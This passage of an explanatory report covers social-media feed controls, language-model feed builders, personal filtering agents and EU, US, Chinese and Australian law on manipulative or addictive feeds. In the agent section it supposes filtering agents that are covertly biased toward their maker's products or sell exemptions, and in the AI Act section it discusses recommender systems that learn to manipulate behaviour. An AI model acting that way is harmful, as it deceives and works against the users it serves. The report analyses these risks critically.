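| Topic | Button beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after using the button |
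|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

It can be reasonable for a feed to bring back a topic that a user has asked not to see. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again, for example, has probably changed her mind. But someone trying to stop gambling may want his request to hold even when his resolve weakens, and the button has no setting for that.

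TikTok puts the button in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, so many people may never find it. Real users are also less persistent than software that rejects every video on a topic. Many of them say the button does little, though Kaplan and colleagues point out that a measurable reduction may still fall short of what someone expected. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

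### Topic settings and requests

Instagram offers a broader control called Your Algorithm. It shows users the topics the system has inferred they like and lets them remove some, add others or ask to see less of something. Meta tested it on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today.

The settings leave out some requests that would lose Meta money or users' attention. Users cannot ask for fewer advertisements, as Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* noted, or for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Since December 2026 American teenagers have been able to opt out of Instagram's algorithm altogether, but adults still can't. Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out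 of the Instagram algorithm*, attributes the teenagers' option to a legal settlement.

Threads users can request changes to their feed in plain language by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Other people can repost it to make the same request. Each request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That suits Meta's own examples, such as following live basketball or avoiding talk of a series the user hasn't seen yet, but it is not much use to someone who wants to stop seeing diet videos for good.

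It is hard to say how many people use these options. Social Media Today predicts that most people won't, as with earlier privacy and security settings, but gives no figures. Platforms have a reason to offer topic controls either way, because a feed that better fits people's interests may also keep them on the platform longer, as Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) observes.

Some people steer feeds through their behaviour instead, including other people's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

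Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically why this can work. A system with limited data learns the majority's tastes first and may recommend popular items to people who would prefer niche ones. If enough majority users deliberately engage with a niche item, the system starts to detect the minority's tastes, and everyone's recommendations can be as good as before or better. But the extra clicks also raise total engagement, so a protest against the algorithm can benefit the platform.

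### Describing a feed in words

Bluesky lets anyone publish a feed that others can choose instead of the default. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of these feeds exist and that some have tens of thousands of users. With a language model to judge each post, a user can create a feed by describing what she wants instead of writing code.

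The hard part for users is describing the feed they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm she can stand until the feed is full of it. Popowski and colleagues asked 400 people to describe a feed in their own words. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what kinds of post would spoil it. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone.

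48 percent of the people who had the interview preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the original and 23 percent were neutral. People who revised alone were almost evenly split, so the improvement came from the questions and not from having a second try. The study compared feeds over a short session, so it can't show whether anyone would still be using their feed a month later.

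A feed tailored to what users say they want can also be one-sided. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference, they mostly removed tweets from the reader's opponents. A user who writes her own ranking instructions could do the same with a single sentence.

### Why control depends on explanations

Suppose a man asks to see less politics and still gets an angry post about immigration. The system may have failed to recognise the post as political. It may have shown him the post because a friend shared it, or because his past replies outweighed his request. He would need to reword the request in the first case, mute the friend in the second and stop replying in the third. Unless he knows the cause, he can only guess, and if he guesses wrong, he will think the control is broken.

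In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) found some evidence for this with a tool for building Bluesky feeds. Ten people tried three versions with increasing numbers of controls. Their experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could check what the feed had done and fix it. The study is very small, but it fits Brown's complaint that "users like you" gives people nothing they can act on.

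Explanations can also mislead. Gamba and colleagues describe research on robo-advisors (programs that invest people's savings) in which legally required explanations sometimes made customers trust the advice more without understanding it better. A useful test of an explanation is whether it helps users change what they see next.

### An agent that filters for the user

A personal AI agent could take over much of this work. It would read the feed before the user does, remove what she doesn't want and reorder the rest according to her instructions. The browser extensions in the experiments by Piccardi and by Stray were early versions, but they followed the researchers' instructions instead of the user's. They show that software outside the platform can filter a feed on a desktop computer, but not that users will like the results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts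 made some people lonelier.

Nobody knows yet whose interests such agents will serve. Gamba and colleagues looked for clues in older software that was presented as acting for its users, and found several ways it came to serve someone else's interests.

The maker of a feed agent could sell companies exemptions from its filtering while still applying it to everyone else. Adblock Plus, a browser extension that hides advertisements, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. From 2011 its maker let through advertisements that met certain standards of size and placement, and charged larger advertisers for this.

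An agent can also favour its maker's other products. Some robo-advisors put customers' money into funds run by affiliated companies, or leave spare cash in accounts that pay below-market interest. A company that owned both an agent and a video app would have a similar incentive, and the user might never notice her agent's slight bias towards that company's videos. Default settings would matter a great deal. At one robo-advisor, investors who had previously held only shares tended to stay at the default of 50 percent.

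The company that controls the underlying software can weaken an agent without banning it. Google's Chrome browser used to let extensions inspect and cancel requests as a page loaded. Google replaced this with a system in which extensions submit a limited list of rules in advance. It said the change was for security and performance, but it also sells more of the affected advertising than any other company. Users can avoid these limits by switching to Firefox, where the independent blocker uBlock Origin still works fully, but someone whose agent couldn't read the Instagram app would have to give up Instagram to avoid the restriction.

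Spam filters are a subtler case because they became more effective but harder to check. Volunteers once ran shared lists of spam senders, with fairly open criteria and a way to appeal. Large email providers replaced these with private classifiers that keep inboxes much cleaner but give senders no explanation when a message doesn't arrive. An agent that filters a feed could likewise please its user every day even though neither she nor anyone else could check what it left out. An agent trained to be used as often as possible would also have the same incentives as the feed it was supposed to filter.

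Much depends on technical rules that companies are writing now. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Platform providers sit on the foundation's governing board, but user organisations have no formal standing there. Gamba and colleagues think the rules are still new enough for users and the public to challenge, though this will become much harder once millions of people rely on software built around them.

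## Where laws and courts draw the line

The European Union, the United States, China and Australia all have rules that affect feeds, but none of them bans ranking an adult's posts by predicted engagement. The EU has done the most to protect adults, while American courts have mainly dealt with harm to children.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Four parts of the law affect feeds.

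Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include asking users again for a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to cancel than to join. The Act defines an interface broadly enough to include any software, so a lawyer could argue that the ban covers ranking, but the examples all concern how an app presents choices.

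Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. They don't have to publish the numerical weights, so a company can disclose that it considers likes and replies without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, even though the weights can decide which of two posts comes first.

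Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile users, meaning it doesn't use their personal data to predict things such as their interests. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a list of the most-watched videos in the country, which still favours whatever gets the most engagement. Platforms don't have to make the version without profiling the default.

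The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how it offered users a feed that isn't based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram users could switch to this feed, but the profiled one returned when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that this broke the Digital Services Act and ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep the user's choice in place. Meta said it would appeal.

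Finally, Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including those caused by their recommender systems. The law firm Schjødt notes in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that two of the four categories of risk involve behavioural addiction. These articles cover what a ranking system is designed to achieve, which the other three mostly don't. But a platform breaks them by failing to assess or reduce a risk, so a regulator has to examine what the company knew and did.

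The Commission, the EU's executive, closed two related cases before 2026. In 2024 it accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw a scheme in its Lite app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for selling the blue tick that had once shown an account was verified, a practice the Commission considered deceptive. Neither decision concerned how a feed ranks posts.

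### The findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings about recommender systems. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

On 6 February, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called this "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

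On 10 July the European Commission accused Meta of much the same thing. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it said Meta had failed to consider features such as autoplay and infinite scroll in its risk assessment and had disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night. It also said that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, and that its parental controls worked only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

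Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced phone use with time limits that most participants could not override immediately. A reminder that disappears with one tap is easier to dismiss, because the user has to decide again whether to stop when she least wants to.

The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Anyone can check whether autoplay is off, but judging whether a ranking formula has become less engagement-oriented is much harder. Meta made its Reels ranking depend less on behaviour alone by adding survey answers, but the change also raised total engagement. The Commission could count that change as an improvement because of what the formula measures, or as a failure because people used the app more.

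The third finding, of 6 November, is specifically about TikTok's ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the problem as a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission says this can harm users' mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially if the users are minors or vulnerable adults.

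Every personalised feed recommends more of what people respond to, including videos about bread, so the finding depends on the subject matter as well as the mechanism. Considering the subject matter makes the harm easier to explain, but it requires TikTok to recognise which videos are risky and for whom. A video about recovering from an eating disorder might help one viewer and upset another.

The legal basis for these accusations is also disputed. The DSA's operative provisions don't use the term "addictive design", and the law firm Slaughter and May treats it as the Commission's own label in *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, its article on the July finding. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, questioned the finding's legality. An earlier Verfassungsblog analysis (2026) pointed out that the Commission's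 press release on TikTok did not identify the DSA articles at issue, and that the full findings were still unpublished in March.

The missing term is a serious problem if the Commission means that infinite scroll is illegal in itself. It matters less for the charge that Meta left infinite scroll out of its risk assessment, because a company can fail to assess a risk even if the law doesn't name it. Outsiders will need to see the evidence to judge that charge.

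If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. On Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. By early December 2026 there was no report of a final decision in any of the three cases.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has explicitly banned manipulative AI since February 2025. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all the elements of Article 5(1)(a). The table applies these elements to an ordinary feed and to the long-horizon system from the earlier example, which learned that showing people intense videos makes them watch more later. The answers are inferences from the legal text, not rulings.

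| Element | Ordinary feed | Feed that learned to shift tastes |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Yes, as the definition includes systems that produce recommendations | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Usually not | Arguably |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing informed decisions | Hard to show | Possibly |
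| It causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Often, in small ways | Yes, if they watch more |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Usually not | Depends on the videos and the person |

The ban can apply to a company whose engineers never meant to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. The third element covers effects as well as aims, and the Act's preamble states that the harm need not be intended. The ban therefore fits the long-horizon system better than Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation does, since that definition depended on what the influencer believed.

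Proving the fourth element is easier for a group than for one person. In the Chinese sleep-reminder experiment, random assignment showed that a small change in ranking raised late-night use, so some people must have stayed up when they otherwise would have stopped. But the experiment did not measure whether the reminders impaired anyone's ability to decide, or whether losing sleep harmed them significantly.

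The ban also concerns behaviour and decisions, not preferences, though Franklin, Tomei and Gorman wanted the law to protect both. If a feed makes a man fonder of angry videos, the ban does not apply unless his new taste leads him to a decision that causes significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

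Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. A feed that learned to show betting videos to people in serious debt might qualify. Loneliness or late-night tiredness alone does not obviously fit any of the listed categories.

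Fines for breaking these bans can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even so, the Commission brought its cases against TikTok and Meta under the DSA, which doesn't require it to prove that a particular technique caused someone to make a harmful decision.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would extend the rules on manipulative design to all businesses (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and it would not apply until twelve months after entering into force.

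Article 10 of the proposal repeats much of the DSA's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces. That ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data-protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface and should close the gap, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for EU-wide infringements.

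The proposal would also clarify how consumer law applies to free services. Consumer law deals with "transactional decisions", and it hasn't always been obvious that watching another video without paying is one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count. A design that unfairly keeps someone scrolling could then break consumer law even if she never buys anything.

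Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app on consecutive days. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposed EU law on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

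For the most part, companies would have to give users a way to turn these features off. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks this leaves too much work to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), she compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so irritating that people blamed the privacy rules. The Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in.

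The consultation figure is weak evidence of what the general public thinks, since it excludes people who opposed any action. But defaults clearly matter, because most participants in the X experiment were using the default ranked feed when it began, although they could have switched.

The Commission has also been inconsistent. In July it told Meta that autoplay and infinite scroll should be off by default, but in November it proposed that businesses in general need only let users switch them off. One possible justification is that the DSA finding concerns two huge services whose risks the Commission has investigated, while the proposed law would also cover small companies.

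ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, objects to the whole category of addictive features. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television count too. ITIF is right that the disorder is not recognised, but consumer law can protect people from designs that work against their own decisions without treating them as ill. The experiment with time limits found that many people wanted to use their phones less than they did. The definition of "excessive" is a bigger problem, because two people can watch for the same two hours and only one may regret it.

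### What American juries and judges decided

No US federal law deals with manipulative feeds in general, so people have sued under older laws on negligence, consumer protection and public nuisance. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their services and had failed to warn of the risks. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., said that using the apps from childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million.

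Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. It did not have to decide whether their feeds harm the average user or whether anyone was manipulated. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but thousands of other families are suing, and it gives both sides an idea of how juries may react.

In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties, according to Ortutay and Yu's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The jury had decided that Meta knowingly damaged children's mental health and hid what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps. In the second stage of the case, the state asked a judge to order changes to the apps, including limits on addictive features.

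On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, of the state's First Judicial District Court, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Ortutay and Yu report that $420 million of this is for treating young people and the rest for prevention, screening and other costs over five years. Together with the earlier $375 million, this comes to $942 million, or about six days of the company's 2025 profit. Meta said it would appeal.

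Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) indicates that the judgment rested on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets courts deal with harm to a whole community. Most of the money therefore pays for treatment, much as a court can order a factory to stop polluting a river and also to pay for the clean-up.

The judge also ordered changes to the apps. Facebook and Instagram must regularly display screens explaining their safety tools. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that the measures for teenagers will last five years. Under-18s may use the apps for no more than 90 hours a month, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026). That averages about three hours a day.

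The reported measures would give teenagers in New Mexico less time with the feed and more information about it, but they wouldn't change how Meta ranks posts.

Ortutay and Yu report that the court said a federal children's privacy law prevented it from making Meta apply age-verification tools to children under 13, because those tools would collect the children's personal data. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still restricted his office.

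Also in August 2026, a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in California. They accuse the company of misleading the public about the safety of its apps and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Deception claims have a legal advantage because they concern what a company said about its product, not how it ranked other people's posts.

In October a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, as reported in Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*. The company was ordered to pay $25 billion, 44 times the August judgment.

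### Whether ranking is product design or speech

American lawsuits over feeds face two main obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment protects free speech, including an editor's choice of what to print. Both obstacles depend on whether ranking posts is more like designing a product or editing a newspaper.

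Two California judges ruled differently on similar claims in 2023. In state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the negligence claims that led to the Los Angeles trial go ahead because they concerned the companies' own design choices. In federal court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks continue, but held that Section 230 blocked claims about endless feeds and engagement-based algorithms.

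The best argument for treating ranking as design is that the harm can arise whatever the posts say. A system that has learned to keep a girl up until two in the morning will do it with dance videos, football or make-up, whichever works best, and its owner isn't trying to tell her anything. A complaint is about the product if it would stay the same after the company replaced every post with a different one that was just as hard to stop watching.

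The best argument for treating ranking as speech is that people keep scrolling because of what the posts contain; an endless feed of blank posts would harm nobody. A court that makes a company change its ranking is therefore changing which speech people see. Li and Gao's criticism that the weights are the platform's own judgement also helps the companies, because editors also judge what deserves attention.

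In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. The majority said that platforms express themselves when they select and order posts according to their own standards. But it explicitly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

Real feeds combine predicted user reactions with content standards. X's formula consists mostly of predicted reactions, which supports the design argument, but it also scores replies to "reply bait" differently, which looks more like a content standard. If courts protect only feeds with content standards, a company could strengthen its legal defence by adding a few.

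The two defences are also hard to combine, because Section 230 covers information that comes from someone else, while the First Amendment defence treats the ranking as the company's own expression. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended videos of a choking challenge. A federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not protect them. Another appeals court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 covers it.

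Companies can argue that their recommendations are like the readers' letters a newspaper prints, where the letters are other people's speech and the selection is the newspaper's. Congress may have meant to protect websites that make such selections, since it passed Section 230 partly to encourage them to remove offensive material.

The case for treating a feature as design seems strongest for autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling, which a company can change without favouring any post over another. It is weaker for ranking, where any change moves some people's posts up and others' down. This helps explain why regulators and judges find it easier to order breaks and time limits than a different ranking formula.

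A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent agrees. In 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law, reasoning that whether such a feed is expressive depends on facts about how each one works.

### China and Australia

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Companies may not use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must tell people that an algorithm is choosing what they see, and give them either recommendations that don't use their personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the personal labels the system uses. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

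These rules cover the aim of the ranking as well as the interface, and they protect adults. On paper, they go further than the DSA. But they also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", so the government restricts companies' influence over users while using the feeds to influence users itself. The maximum fine under the rules is only 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000, though Chinese regulators have other ways to put pressure on a company.

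The sleep reminders that ended up keeping people awake appeared in China just as these rules came into force. Even a company that tries to obey a ban on leading users into addiction may therefore find it hard, unless it measures its system's effects for weeks after each change.

Australia has focused on age, and since December 2025 it has required the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The government also plans to let people opt out of algorithmic feeds, a measure similar to the EU's Article 38. Its effect would depend on the same details, such as whether people can find the setting and whether the app saves their choice.

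### How the rules treat a manipulated adult

The table compares what each set of rules covers. The third row from the bottom describes court cases because the United States has no general statute on feeds.

| Rules | Interface | Profiling | Aim of the ranking | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Bans manipulative design | Largest platforms must offer a feed without it | Covered indirectly, through the duty to reduce risks | Extra protection |
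| EU AI Act | Covered if part of a banned technique | Not limited by the manipulation ban | Covered if the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm | Bans exploiting age |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Bans manipulative design and requires off switches | Limits some advertising and pricing | Not directly | Extra protection, with more in the KIDS Act |
| US court cases | Juries can find it negligent | Companies can be liable for misleading people about data | Disputed | Main concern |
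| China's 2022 rules | Requires notice and an off switch | Users can avoid it | Bans models that lead to addiction | Extra protection |
| Australia | – | Opt-out planned | – | No accounts under 16 |

The woman in the outrage case asked for fewer angry political posts but keeps getting them because she replies to them. Suppose she is an adult living in the EU and now argues with strangers until one in the morning. She can switch to a feed without profiling, complain to her national regulator, or sue for compensation if she can show that a breach of the DSA harmed her. Her best argument may be that the "not interested" button is deceptive because it does very little. The AI Act would probably not help her, because she would have to show significant harm.

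The Digital Fairness Act might help more, because it would treat her continued scrolling as a decision that companies may not unfairly distort. It would also recognise that circumstances, not just age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But under the proposed wording, the circumstance must be serious enough to impair her judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary tiredness probably wouldn't, even though a feed can learn to exploit either.

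In the United States she would have much less to rely on. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, but only if they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practices' benefits. Meta's lawyers would point out that she could have closed the app. She could sue for negligence, but K.G.M. won her case as an adult over harm she suffered in childhood, and a jury may be less sympathetic to someone who started at 30. Her position would be stronger if Meta had publicly promised that the button worked.

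EU and US law differ most on political influence. The EU requires the largest platforms to assess risks that include effects on elections and public debate, so a regulator could ask X what it has done about a political tilt in its feed. In the United States, a company that openly chose to favour one party's posts would have a strong First Amendment defence, because it would be choosing which political views to promote, as newspapers have always done. A company whose feed favoured one party by accident, through the weight it gave to replies, would find it harder to argue that it had expressed anything.
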